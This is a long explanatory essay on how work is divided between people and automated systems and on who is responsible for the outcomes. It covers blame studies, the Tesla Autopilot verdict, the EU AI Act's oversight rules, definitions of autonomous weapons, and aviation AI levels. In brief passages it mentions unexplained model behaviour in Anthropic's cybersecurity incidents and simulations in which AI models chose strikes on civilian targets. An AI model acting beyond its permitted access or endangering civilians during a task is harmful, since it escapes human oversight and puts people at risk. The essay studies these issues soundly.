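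The effort the alternatives require is a more practical concern. Colouring the table need not take long. For the 137 spacecraft functions that NASA's engineers assessed, a table for one person and one computer would have 548 cells to colour, compared with nearly 4,800 answers on NASA's forms. Most of the effort comes later, in working out the requirements for each relationship, building the tools and checking their effects on one another. A simulation needs even more detail, including when each action is due and how long it takes.

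The results are also less general. The row for the patrol boat applies to one camera, one program and one kind of operator, and the coastguard would have to revise it whenever the software improved. A designer can use a stage model before any of these details exist, for example to predict trouble when an alert filter fails. Researchers still disagree about how good such predictions are. In a reply to Kaber, another researcher on levels of automation, Jamieson and Skraaning describe a "frustrating discrepancy" between the models' predictions and real-life observations. They welcome his suggestion that new models should include teamwork and trust.

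Coordination also requires communication, which is sometimes too slow or unavailable. A signal takes between 4 and 22 minutes to travel from Earth to Mars, as Caldwell, Nyre-Yu and Hill note in *Advances in Human-Automation Collaboration, Coordination and Dynamic Function Allocation*. Drivers therefore send a rover its waypoints and leave it to avoid obstacles by itself. Designers of an uncrewed boat likewise have to decide in advance what it may do alone if it loses its satellite link.

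Very little evidence shows which approach produces better systems. The robotics contest did not isolate the effect of coactive design, and neither the cockpit simulation nor the air traffic simulation involved real people. Eric Johnson's report treats its measures as validated because they detected problems known from earlier research. But the team had built some of those problems into the model and left experiments with pilots for later.

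The experiment with US Army aviators gives some indirect evidence about designing for coordination. Choosing when to hand over a task, a form of directability, helped the aviators, but the automation's explanations, a form of observability, did not. A designer therefore can't assume that more information is better.

Researchers could compare the two methods directly by having several teams design controls for the same patrol boat, half using a table of stages and half an interdependence table. Operators would then use each design in routine work and during failures, and the researchers would count the hours each team had spent on its design.

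## Who is responsible when each stage has a different performer

The person who makes the final decision may not be responsible for the outcome, although companies and governments often imply otherwise when they promise that a person will make it. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) repeats the example of a weapon's operator who sits in an isolated room and presses a button to authorise the weapon to fire whenever a light goes on. A table of stages would list her as performing the decision stage. But she knows nothing about the target, so we could hardly blame her if it turned out to be a school bus.

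We can fairly blame someone for a decision only if she had knowledge, time, a real alternative and the power to act. Suppose a bank's software flags suspicious payments, and an analyst decides whether to block or release each one. She releases a fraudulent payment, and a customer loses the deposit on a house. If her screen showed only a risk score, she lacked the knowledge to judge the payment. If she had 300 flagged payments to clear in an eight-hour shift, she had 96 seconds for each, too little time to reach the customer. If the bank disciplines analysts who block too many payments, she may not have had a real alternative to releasing it. And if the money left the account before she saw the flag, she had no power to stop it.

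A missing condition doesn't always excuse her. If she skipped the training on what the scores mean, for example, we can blame her for not understanding them. Even if she meets all four conditions, she may not be the only one responsible, because her managers may have known for months that the software missed this kind of fraud.

A person who has the power to act but lacks the knowledge to use it can even do harm. Smith, Mott and Williams (2024), in *Perspectives on Level of Autonomy Decisions in Space Robotics*, interviewed five professionals who work on space robots. One described a company that let people abort the system to build trust in it, although an abort at the wrong time could have increased the risk.

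### Measuring a person's contribution

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, set out to measure how much a person contributes to what a joint system does. They build on the four-stage model. The person and the machine can each gather information, analyse it and select an action, and the design of the system determines how their selections combine into the action it carries out, *Z*. The person's score is

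*H*(*Z* | *Y*₁ … *Y*ₘ, *Y*ₐ, *Y*ₛ) / *H*(*Z*)

where *Y*₁ to *Y*ₘ are the machine's readings, *Y*ₐ is its analysis and *Y*ₛ is the action it selects. *H* is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. To calculate it, we multiply the probability of each possible outcome by its base-2 logarithm, add up the results and reverse the sign. The bottom of the fraction is the total uncertainty about the action, and the top is the uncertainty that remains once we know all the machine's variables. The score is 0 if those variables completely determine the action and 1 if they don't help us predict it at all.

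If the machine only recommends yes or no and an operator then decides, the operator's responsibility score is the uncertainty about her choice given the recommendation, divided by the total uncertainty about her choice. If the machine recommends yes and no equally often, an operator who always follows it also says yes half the time, so the total uncertainty is 1 bit. Her score is 0 because no uncertainty about her choice remains once we know the recommendation.

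Another operator also says yes half the time but departs from the recommendation at random 10% of the time. Once we know the recommendation, the remaining uncertainty about her answer is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or about 0.47 bits, so she scores about 0.47. The table adds three more operators.

| What the operator does | Score |
| --- | --- |
| Always follows the machine | 0 |
| Departs from it at random in 10% of cases | 0.47 |
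| Corrects it in exactly the 10% of cases where it is wrong, half of them yes and half no | 0.47 |
| Ignores it and tosses a coin | 1 |
| Always does the opposite | 0 |

The operator who scores 0.47 changed 10% of the outcomes, and we can't tell from her score whether she made them better or worse. The last operator changed every outcome and still scores 0, because we can predict all her choices from the machine's recommendations. The score therefore doesn't measure an operator's share of the blame or the share of outcomes she changed.

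Douer and Meyer avoid these odd cases in their main calculations by assuming a rational person who knows how accurate the machine is and makes the best use of both its output and her own observations. They apply the measure to a weapon that classifies objects as targets or non-targets, where sensitivity is the ability to tell the two apart. If the machine is more than twice as sensitive as the operator, her score falls below 20%, and if it is more than three times as sensitive, her score is close to zero. She scores higher if she and the machine's designers disagree about how bad each kind of error is, because she then has a reason to rely less on a machine more sensitive than she is.

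They also find that an operator in the loop can have the same score as one on the loop. In their model, both operators receive the same information and can choose the same actions, and they differ only in whether the weapon fires when the operator does nothing. This result depends on ignoring time. A person with a short veto window may not have time to make the choice they assume she makes.

The measure also requires the abilities of the person and the machine to stay the same while researchers collect the data. If the operator loses skill through lack of practice, as Bainbridge predicted, researchers have to calculate the score again.

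### What people contributed and what they felt

Douer and Meyer tested the measure in two experiments with students in Tel Aviv, 60 in the first and 30 in the second. The students played factory inspectors who had to accept short rectangles as intact and reject tall ones as defective, although the heights of the two kinds overlapped. A red or green square showed how an automatic system had classified each rectangle. Each student worked through 100 items with each of two systems, and the first 50 served as practice.

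In the first experiment, the researchers varied how accurate the students and the systems were. Students were less accurate when the two kinds of rectangle overlapped more. In the second experiment, less accurate students used two accurate systems. One used the threshold for calling an item defective that was best for the students themselves. The other was set to miss almost no defects, so it raised far more false alarms. The researchers calculated a score for an ideal user, measured the students' actual scores from their choices, and asked the students to rate their contribution from 1 to 7.

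| Students | System | Calculated | Measured | Felt (1–7) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Less accurate | Less accurate | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Less accurate | Accurate | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| Accurate | Less accurate | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| Accurate | Accurate | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |
| Less accurate (second experiment) | Accurate, same threshold | 12% | 43% | 2.3 |
| Less accurate (second experiment) | Accurate, many false alarms | 73% | 85% | 4.2 |

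Across the six rows, the measured scores have a correlation of 0.98 with the calculated scores and 0.94 with the felt scores. The model is therefore good at predicting where people will contribute more. It is much worse at predicting the amount that less accurate people contribute when they use an accurate system with the same threshold. They contributed more than three times as much as an ideal user would have, which made their results worse. In the first experiment, these students would have done better by ignoring the rectangles and copying the system.

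"Felt" responsibility here mostly means felt contribution. The three questions used to measure it were whether the students had used the system's indications, had relied on them more than on their own ability, and could have done as well without them. Another question was whether a person using the system "remains responsible for the classification process". Less accurate students in the first experiment gave this an average of 4.3 for the accurate system, compared with 2.5 for their own contribution. The questions differ too much for an exact comparison, but the students may well have thought that someone could contribute little and still be responsible.

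### Agreeing every time

This distinction leads to an objection. Suppose a pharmacist checks every order that a dosing program produces for a year. Every order is correct and she approves them all, so she scores 0. But she still has a duty to check, and we would blame her if she stopped and an overdose got through.

The reply is that the measure covers only causal contribution. Douer and Meyer distinguish this from role responsibility, and a person can have a duty without changing any outcomes. They have the opposite worry, that an organisation will assign someone a duty and then treat her as though she had determined the result. The reply is sound, but it also means a regulator can't use a low score to show that a check is pointless. The pharmacist's check may be worth keeping to catch the one order in 100,000 that is wrong.

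The score is an average over many cases, so it can't be used to judge a single decision. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) adds two measures that can. Its opening example is the Swiss bank UBS, which in 2011 reported losing over $2 billion through one trader's unauthorised deals. An inquiry found that the bank had failed to act on a warning from its own risk systems, and its chief executive and two other senior managers resigned. Whether they deserved to lose their jobs depends partly on how often such warnings were false and what else the managers knew.

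One of the new measures estimates how much of the assessment behind a decision came from the person's own information. The other compares the expected value of the person's choice with that of the best choice available, given what she knew. In the researchers' example, a system warns of a problem. The chance of a real problem is 72% based on the warning alone and 1% based on what the person has seen. Combining the two gives 8%. She ignores the warning, and the problem turns out to be real. Her own information accounts for 79% of the assessment, so she contributed a lot to a bad outcome. But her decision gets the highest score for reasonableness, because ignoring the warning was the best choice given what she knew.

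This answers part of the objection, because the pharmacist's approvals would also count as reasonable. But so would those of a colleague who never opened the patient's file, because approving was her best choice if all she knew was that the program was nearly always right. The measure is based only on the information she had, so it doesn't account for her duty to get more.

### Gaps, crumple zones and control

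Philosophers disagree about whether anyone is to blame when a machine causes harm that nobody could have predicted. In 2004, Andreas Matthias argued that we can hold someone responsible for a machine only if that person has enough control over what it does. A machine that learns can change its behaviour after it leaves the factory, so the programmer no longer determines its rules and the operator may not be able to find out what they are. He called the result a responsibility gap.

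Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons in 2007. Suppose such a weapon chooses by itself to attack soldiers who have surrendered. Neither the programmers nor the commander chose the attack, and the programmers may have warned the army that the weapon was unpredictable. We can't punish the weapon, because it can't suffer. Sparrow held that a war can be just only if someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths in it, so he concluded that armies should not use these weapons.

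One reply is that a commander who chooses to send out an unpredictable weapon can answer for the risk she took. This works well if she knew what could go wrong and less well if nobody did. In 2016, Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller argued instead that regulators could set a tolerance for weapons similar to the agreed safety standard for bridges. If a bridge collapses although everybody met a reasonable standard, we may accept that nobody is to blame. A third option is strict product liability, which compensates the victims without establishing whether anyone acted wrongly.

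Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents suggest that gaps in responsibility are often partial. The company could not fully explain its model's behaviour, but leaving the internet connection open was an ordinary human error that someone can be held responsible for.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where blame wrongly falls on the nearest human operator, which protects the technology and the company behind it. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Her examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979 and the crash of Air France flight 447 in 2009. Public accounts of both focused on mistakes by the operators and pilots. A moral crumple zone can exist even where there is no responsibility gap, because the people who deserve the blame may be easy to identify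 but further from the accident.

Critics can reply that the nearest operator is sometimes at fault. A pilot who ignores a clear warning is not a scapegoat just because the aircraft also had a flaw. So before calling an operator a moral crumple zone, we need to judge separately how much blame she deserved, and the four conditions from the bank example are one way to do that.

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed in 2018 that a system is under meaningful human control if it meets two conditions. The tracking condition is that the system's behaviour responds to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. The tracing condition is that we can trace the outcome to at least one person involved in designing or using the system who understands what it can do and accepts moral responsibility for its effects. Neither condition requires anyone to approve each action.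 An uncrewed patrol boat that keeps clear of swimmers could be under meaningful human control while its commander is asleep, if she understands its limits. A weapon whose operator presses a button when a light goes on could fail both conditions.

An objection to tracking is that people's reasons conflict. The commander wants to catch smugglers, the fishermen want to be left alone, and the government wants to avoid an incident with its neighbour. Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci later suggested ordering reasons by how directly they bear on an action, from an operator's immediate intentions to the general norms of society. This helps designers list the reasons, but they still have to choose which should take priority. Tracing is difficult when no single person understands the whole system. Defenders of tracing can answer that an organisation should train someone to understand it before using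 it, which makes the condition demanding but not impossible.

Douer and Meyer want to use their score to measure meaningful human involvement because they think control requires some causal contribution. But if the boat does exactly what a sensible commander would want and its commander approves every action, she scores 0, even though both of the philosophers' conditions may hold. The score counts the boat's behaviour as the machine's contribution, although she influenced it earlier by helping decide how the boat should behave.

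### Whom people blame

*Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018) tested how the public assigns blame by describing accidents in which a car killed a pedestrian and asking people to rate those involved. Each shared-control car had a primary driver and a secondary driver who was supposed to correct the primary driver's mistakes, and either could be a person or a machine. In some stories, the primary driver was on a safe course and the secondary driver wrongly intervened. In others, the primary driver made a mistake and the secondary driver failed to correct it.

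When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver, and whether it was a person or a machine made no significant difference (average ratings of 53.4 and 49.8). When both made a mistake, participants blamed the person more, by about 17 points in the first study, which had 786 participants. The gap arose because they blamed a machine less when its partner was a person. A machine that was the primary driver received a blame rating of 68.0 with another machine as its partner but 57.2 with a person, although it did the same thing in both cases.

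A similar gap appeared in a second study but not in a third, where the car had to hit either one pedestrian or five. The ratings combine blame with causal responsibility. The machine's ratings also cover both the car and the company that made it, so they don't show how participants would have divided blame between car and company.

*Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* (Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, 2022) tested whether people take a driver's ability into account. The 250 participants each read one of five stories in which an automated car suddenly asked the driver to take over, the driver failed to do so, and the car crashed. The driver had been attentive, briefly distracted or distracted for longer. The distraction was either deliberate, such as looking for a podcast, or unintentional, such as daydreaming about a holiday.

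Participants recognised that a distracted driver was less able to avoid the crash, but they rated her about 10 points more responsible than an attentive driver on a 100-point scale. They also did not shift responsibility to the car or its manufacturer, which scored about 65 and 56 points lower than the driver, respectively, in the study's statistical model.

Beckers and colleagues consider this unreasonable, since automation itself makes drivers lose attention. Participants' comments suggest a defence of their ratings based on the driver having chosen to use the car and agreed to supervise it. We similarly blame drunk drivers for crashes they were too drunk to avoid, because they chose to drink. The argument is fair against the driver who looked for a podcast but weaker against the driver whose mind wandered, and participants treated the two much the same. Most participants had never or rarely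 driven a partly automated car, so they may not have known how hard it is to keep watching one.

In a legal setting, people held a person less responsible as the machine did more of the work. Liu and Li (2026), in *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, gave 300 adults a story about a legal decision that underweighted mitigating information.

| AI's part in the decision | Human reviewer's responsibility (1–7) | AI's responsibility (1–7) |
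| --- | --- | --- |
| Searches and organises documents | 5.56 | 1.99 |
| Recommends a decision, which the reviewer can examine and change | 4.44 | 3.22 |
| Does most of the analysis, and the reviewer mainly checks for procedural errors | 3.87 | 4.76 |

The reviewer took part in the final step in all three versions, so participants didn't assign responsibility by that step alone. But the versions changed the AI's work, the reviewer's authority and her chances to intervene together, so we can't tell which of these mattered. The results may differ from those for drivers because the legal story stated what the reviewer could do, but participants had to work out what a distracted driver could do.

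Other findings also conflict. *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* cites a study in which people judged a crash more harshly when automation caused it than when a person did. Taken together, these results don't support a general rule that people excuse machines.

### The Autopilot verdict

Awad and colleagues feared that juries would blame drivers too much and so put too little pressure on car makers. A Florida jury heard such a case in 2025. According to Insurance Journal (2026), George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, in Key Largo in April 2019. He dropped his phone, and when he bent down to look for it, the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

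On August 1, 2025, the jury divided the fault between McGee and Tesla and returned a $243 million verdict against Tesla. WSHB's *Benavides v. Tesla*, an analysis by a law firm that represents defendants, describes this as the first US verdict to hold Tesla liable for a death tied directly to Autopilot's operation. Washington Legal Foundation, which supports Tesla's appeal, notes in *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) that the jury found McGee primarily responsible. It argues that a company with the smaller share of fault should not have to pay $200 million in punitive damages.

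That argument conflates the division of fault, which concerns how much each party contributed to the crash, with punitive damages, which concern how badly a party behaved. A company could contribute less than the driver and still have behaved recklessly. The foundation also denies that Tesla did anything reprehensible, but that is a separate dispute.

As in the experiments, the jury put more of the fault on the driver. But it also blamed the company, which Awad and colleagues had feared juries might not do. One reason may be that jurors learn far more about a case than people who read a short story. Electrek, a news site on electric vehicles, notes that this jury saw internal Tesla evidence and considered how the company had marketed Autopilot. A single verdict can't show what juries usually do.

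In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, saying the trial evidence "more than supports" it. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), a page about its brief supporting Tesla, still listed the appeal as pending in August 2026. The Chamber objects that the verdict would make car makers liable for leaving out safety features that are not standard in the industry. Florida's legislature considered a bill to limit the liability of companies that make advanced driving systems, but it died in committee in March.

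### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

After an accident, a court considers whether a person could have prevented it. Article 14 of the EU AI Act instead requires suppliers to make sure beforehand that people can oversee an AI system effectively during use. This applies to systems that the Act classifies as high-risk.

According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the supplier must enable overseers, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to understand what the system can and cannot do, monitor it, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly and stay aware of automation bias. *Art. 14 Human Oversight*, a compliance guide from myctrl.tools, adds that overseers must be able to decide not to use the system or to disregard its output, and to interrupt or stop it.

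These abilities cover three of the four conditions for blaming the bank's analyst. Understanding the system is a kind of knowledge, disregarding its output is an alternative, and stopping it is a power to act. The fourth condition, time, is not on the list, although a court could reasonably hold that nobody can oversee a system effectively in two seconds per case. A formal alternative may not be enough if the overseer's employer punishes her for using it. Awareness of automation bias may not prevent it either, since many of the students Manzey and colleagues tested accepted a false diagnosis despite a warning to check.

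The article is stricter about systems that identify people from biometric data, such as their faces. *EU AI Act human oversight* explains that nobody may act on an identification until two competent people have separately confirmed it. A countersignature does not count as the second confirmation. The rule does not apply to some uses in policing, migration, border control and asylum, where it is deemed disproportionate under EU or national law.

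Article 14 was due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it a few days before that date. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, it now applies from December 2, 2027, for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from August 2, 2028, for AI in products that fall under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I.

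## Rules for weapons, aircraft and cars that are written in stages

The EU AI Act exempts military systems from Article 14 and leaves aircraft and cars largely to their own sectors' rules. Those rules often list functions or stages, and how the law treats a system depends on which of them the machine performs.

### Three definitions of an autonomous weapon

Under Directive 3000.09 of the US Defense Department, now called the Department of War, a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", even if an operator can override it. A gun that fires unless its crew cancel within ten seconds is therefore autonomous, but it would not be if it had to wait for their approval. A weapon is semi-autonomous if its designers intend it to engage only targets, or groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

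The current wording dates from January 2023. The lawyer Aurel Sari and the philosophers Björn Lundgren and Nathan Wood were still citing that version in the second half of 2026.

The directive requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it doesn't require anyone to approve each shot. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. This rule exempts semi-autonomous weapons and some supervised defences, such as guns that protect a crewed ship from incoming missiles.

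The Phalanx gun has been in service since 1980. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) reports that the gun searches for threats, evaluates and tracks them, fires, and checks whether it has destroyed them, all without operator input. A machine can therefore perform every step of the targeting cycle without modern AI.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) calls selecting and engaging targets the "critical functions" of a weapon. Its definition of autonomous weapons is close to the American one, but it wants the definition to carry much stricter duties. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes banning autonomous weapons that target people and limiting the others to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships.

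The ICRC's reason for the second limit is that an object's status can change before the weapon strikes. An army might use a civilian bus to carry soldiers in the morning and return it to its normal route by the afternoon. A weapon programmed in the morning to attack that kind of bus could then kill civilians. A warship is much less likely to become a civilian object in the meantime.

The third definition comes from a group of government experts who meet under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The group adopted its report on 4 September 2026, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). The report describes a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target "in a way that results in loss of life", without intervention by its operator.

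The experts had argued over the word "lethal" because the same weapon may kill people in one attack and only destroy equipment in another. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* describes an earlier compromise in which "lethal" meant having the capacity to kill, even if a particular use killed nobody. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, consider the adopted wording far too broad, since even a system built only to shoot down missiles can cause loss of life if the debris lands on a town.

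Adding "identify" could make the definition narrower, because a weapon must now perform three functions by itself instead of two. Suppose a naval officer confirms that six radar contacts are enemy boats, and an uncrewed vessel then chooses which of them to attack and when. The vessel selects and engages the targets, but a person identified them, so a government could argue that the UN definition doesn't cover the vessel. Under the US directive, the answer would depend on whether the officer selected the six boats as a group or only identified them.

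| Definition | What the machine does alone | What follows, or would follow |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US directive (2023) | Selects and engages | Design for appropriate human judgment, and senior review with some exceptions |
| Red Cross | Selects and engages | A proposed ban on targeting people, and a limit to objects that are military by nature |
| UN expert group (2026) | Identifies, selects and engages, with loss of life | Proposed duties of human judgement and control |

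### The treaty conference of November 2026

The UN group's definition is part of a longer set of proposed rules. According to the ICRC, the July 2026 draft would prohibit using a lethal autonomous weapon if nobody can anticipate and limit its effects as the law requires. It also calls for human judgement and control, for testing in realistic and varied conditions, and for identification, selection and engagement to be adequately predictable and reliable. The last requirement applies to each of these three functions, so an army couldn't meet it just by showing that the weapon reliably hits the targets it selects.

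None of this is binding yet. The convention's members met in Geneva in November 2026 to decide whether to negotiate a treaty. They work by consensus, and opposition from the United States, Russia and others blocked negotiations, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The members instead gave the expert group 2027 and 2028 to draft an international instrument. Governments will decide afterwards whether it will be a binding protocol or a voluntary framework.

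The United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that existing law already covers autonomous weapons. The campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. Switzerland, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the result a significant step forward, and the ICRC said it regretted the outcome.

### What "select" leaves unclear

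Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions already requires people who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. Sari asks when they have to verify this if a machine selects the target, and the answer depends on what selecting involves.

NATO selects targets for planned operations in many steps. Political leaders first decide which kinds of target the alliance may consider. Staff then list candidates, check the intelligence behind them and assess whether each is lawful. They rank the approved targets, and before firing, the attacking unit must confirm that the object it is about to attack is the one on the list. Sari describes this as a series of filters, which fits the argument that filtering can be a form of decision.

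An autonomous weapon usually takes over only near the end of the targeting process. A person chooses a category of target, such as a certain type of radar vehicle, and the weapon searches for objects that match. If "selecting" a target includes choosing the category, no current weapon does it entirely by itself. If it means only finding a particular vehicle, the weapon does select targets by itself, but the definition then ignores the person's contribution. Sari concludes that the definition should focus on how the operator and the system divide the work.

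He separates verification into four elements: gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding the target's legal status and picking out the individual target. If a commander launches a weapon that will spend an hour searching a strip of land for enemy radar vehicles, the work might be divided as follows.

| Element | Before launch | During the flight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gathering information | Staff study where the enemy keeps its radars | The weapon's sensors scan the strip |
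| Assessing reliability | Engineers test how often the software makes mistakes | The software estimates how well an object matches |
| Deciding legal status | The commander and her lawyer decide that this type of radar is a lawful target | Nobody reconsiders the question |
| Picking out the target | Not yet possible | The weapon chooses one vehicle |

The commander can't complete the last element before launch, because she doesn't know which vehicle the weapon will find. This could matter a lot even if the software is good. Suppose it recognises every radar vehicle but mistakes 2% of civilian lorries for one. If the strip contains three radar vehicles and 200 lorries, it will identify about seven targets, four of them lorries. With ten lorries in the strip, it would probably make no mistake. The commander's check of the category would be the same in both cases.

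According to Sari, the ICRC suggests that the operator must finish verifying the target before launching the weapon. He argues that the duty to verify continues until someone or something has identified the particular object, so nobody can fulfil it at launch. The same problem affects the rule against disproportionate civilian harm, because a commander can't fully weigh the harm of hitting a target she hasn't yet verified.

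The ICRC's position makes it clearer who has the duty, but it works well only where the commander can be confident about what the weapon will encounter. Sari's position better describes what happens during the flight, but it makes responsibility harder to assign, because the machine performs part of the check and can't have a legal duty to perform it. The commander could still be at fault for launching the weapon without finding out how many lorries used the road.

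### Naming the functions that are autonomous

Lundgren and Wood think the usual definitions are too broad to support detailed rules. Weapons that select and engage targets by themselves include landmines and missiles that home in on radar signals, as well as armed drones. Read literally, the definitions could also include guard dogs, human soldiers, and chatbots that choose people online and send them propaganda. They could exclude a drone with a broken sensor, because it can't select targets while the sensor is broken.

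One proposal starts with a base definition of an autonomous weapon as a machine-based weapon system that, when activated and working properly, can identify, select and engage targets without human input at the time. Rulemakers would then add whatever matters for their purpose, such as whether the weapon is designed to attack people or objects, can move, or can change its own programming.

The most relevant addition is a list of which functions are autonomous, which Lundgren and Wood suggest taking from the OODA loop or, for more detail, from the targeting cycle. They point out that a machine that tracks a target identified by a person raises fewer concerns than one that finds the target and leaves the tracking to a person. Both systems automate one of the two steps, so counting automated steps would not distinguish them.

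A rule for the radar-hunting weapon could list finding, fixing, tracking and engaging as autonomous steps, require evidence that each is reliable, and leave the choice of target category to a commander. This would be better than calling the whole weapon autonomous, because an investigator would know which step to examine after a wrong strike.

But their template gives a single level of autonomy for all the functions on the list. A weapon that tracks with no supervision but allows a veto before firing would need two levels, one for each function, as in the NASA engineers' scoring. Lundgren and Wood acknowledge that even "find" may be too broad, because it can include gathering data, assessing it and flagging something as hostile. A longer list may also make it easier for a manufacturer to describe a product so that it falls just outside a rule.

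The scheme is presented as a neutral way to define systems, not as a recommendation about which ones governments should allow. Governments that disagree about banning a weapon could use it to make sure they are discussing the same weapon.

### Software that recommends while a person decides

All three definitions leave out systems that find targets or propose plans but don't fire. Sari explains that these decision-support systems inform a human decision and have no physical effects of their own. At least one person must therefore act on the software's output before an attack can happen.

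| Programme | What it reportedly does | Closest stage in the four-stage model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lattice, from the US company Anduril | Combines many sensors to detect, track and classify objects | Information acquisition and analysis |
| Project Maven, United States | Detects and classifies objects in video and satellite images | Information acquisition and analysis |
| Habsora, Israel | Cross-checks phone, image and location data and suggests targets | Information analysis and decision |
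| Defense Llama, United States | Proposes courses of action and analyses adversaries | Decision |
| Thunderforge, United States | Drafts plans and orders and tests them in simulated wargames | Decision |

The last two come from a survey of US contracts by Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*. He distinguishes systems that help commanders observe and orient from those that shape the decision by suggesting what to do. He puts Maven in the second group, although Sari describes it mainly as software for detecting and classifying objects. In *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, Park, Shim and Kim (2026) cite reports that the Maven Smart System now includes Anthropic's Claude, which helps prioritise potential targets. Maven may therefore have moved from one stage into the next, but that would not make it an autonomous weapon.

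The definitions don't take into account how closely a person checks a system's recommendations. Suppose that software searches the phone and location records of 10,000 people and recommends 50 of them as targets. An officer has an hour to approve or reject the names, or 72 seconds for each. The software isn't an autonomous weapon under any of the definitions, however often she agrees with it, and cutting her time to ten seconds per name wouldn't change that. The Phalanx gun is an autonomous weapon under the US definition, although it is mostly meant to shoot at missiles. The officer's software would become part of an autonomous system if the army connected it to a weapon and gave her a limited time to veto the names instead of asking for her approval.

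Planning software can limit a decision in the same way as the coastguard's list of ways to stop a vessel. Park and colleagues divide military planning into analysing the mission, developing courses of action, analysing them and deciding on one. They propose using AI throughout. The commander would then never consider a plan that the software left out.

The choice of software also affects which plans she sees. Drinkall ran 90 simulated crises in which AI models acted for governments and chose what to attack. LLaMA-3.1 chose an average of 3.47 strikes on civilian targets per simulation, while Gemini-2.5 chose 0.90. These are old general-purpose models, and no human officer reviewed their choices, so we can't use the figures to predict how many civilians a real system would endanger. But the figures suggest that an army makes part of its decision about civilian harm when it buys the software.

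There is a reasonable case for leaving these systems out of the definitions. A rule covering everything that influences an attack would also cover maps and weather forecasts. The officer's legal duty to verify each target applies whether a machine or a colleague suggested it. Sari also notes that some of these systems leave people a substantive choice, while others leave them only a result to confirm.

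That case supports separate rules for decision support, which could address matters the weapons definitions don't cover. For example, they could require an army to give an officer enough time and evidence to reject a target, and to record how often she does so. Lundgren and Wood's scheme has room for such rules because it first defines autonomous systems in general and then adds weapons.

The United States and China have also discussed human control without saying where it would apply. After their presidents met in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reported his remark and noted that no written statement from the talks included the agreement. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front*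 (2026) quotes China's account, which said AI should remain "always under human control".

Neither published account specifies the stage at which this control applies. A general who chose a category of target a week earlier was involved in the decision, and so was the officer who had 72 seconds for each name. So both governments could keep such a promise while using very different systems.

### Aircraft: six levels of authority

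European aviation guidance covers recommendations as well as actions. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) set out its levels of AI in *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications*, whose second issue dates from 2024. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, a step towards turning the guidance into formal rules.

The levels follow the order of the four-stage model. Level 1 systems help people gather and analyze information or choose an action. For example, one might help an airliner's crew decide whether to divert because of a storm. Level 2 systems also carry out actions, and level 3 systems do so with little or no human supervision.

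| Level | What the AI might do | What the crew do | Crew's authority |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1A, human augmentation | Collect weather reports and predict the remaining fuel | Choose an airport and fly there | Full |
| 1B, human assistance | Recommend an airport | Accept or reject it, and fly there | Full |
| 2A, cooperation | Work out and fly a route under the crew's direction | Direct the system, monitor it and step in if necessary | Full |
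| 2B, collaboration | Choose an airport and fly there under supervision | Supervise, share information and exchange tasks with the system | Partial |
| 3A, safeguarded automation | Handle the diversion and alert the crew to a problem | Respond to the alert | Limited |
| 3B, no supervision | Handle the whole diversion | Nothing | None |

A company that wants approval for such a system must first identify its users and their tasks. It then describes the conditions in which the system will operate and how the system and its users will share the work. It breaks the system into functions, proposes a level and justifies it. It must also assess safety, security and ethical risks, and show that the training data are suitable and that the software works on cases that weren't in those data.

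At Level 2, people and AI share the execution of a task, so the company has further duties. In cooperation, the division of work is set in advance, and the system must report to the crew what it is doing. In collaboration, people and AI work towards a shared goal and may reallocate tasks during the flight, so the designer must help them keep a common understanding of the situation. Where procedures require a person to validate the AI's decision, the system must be able to prompt them to do so. These requirements are close to what Matthew Johnson and his colleagues called observability and directability.

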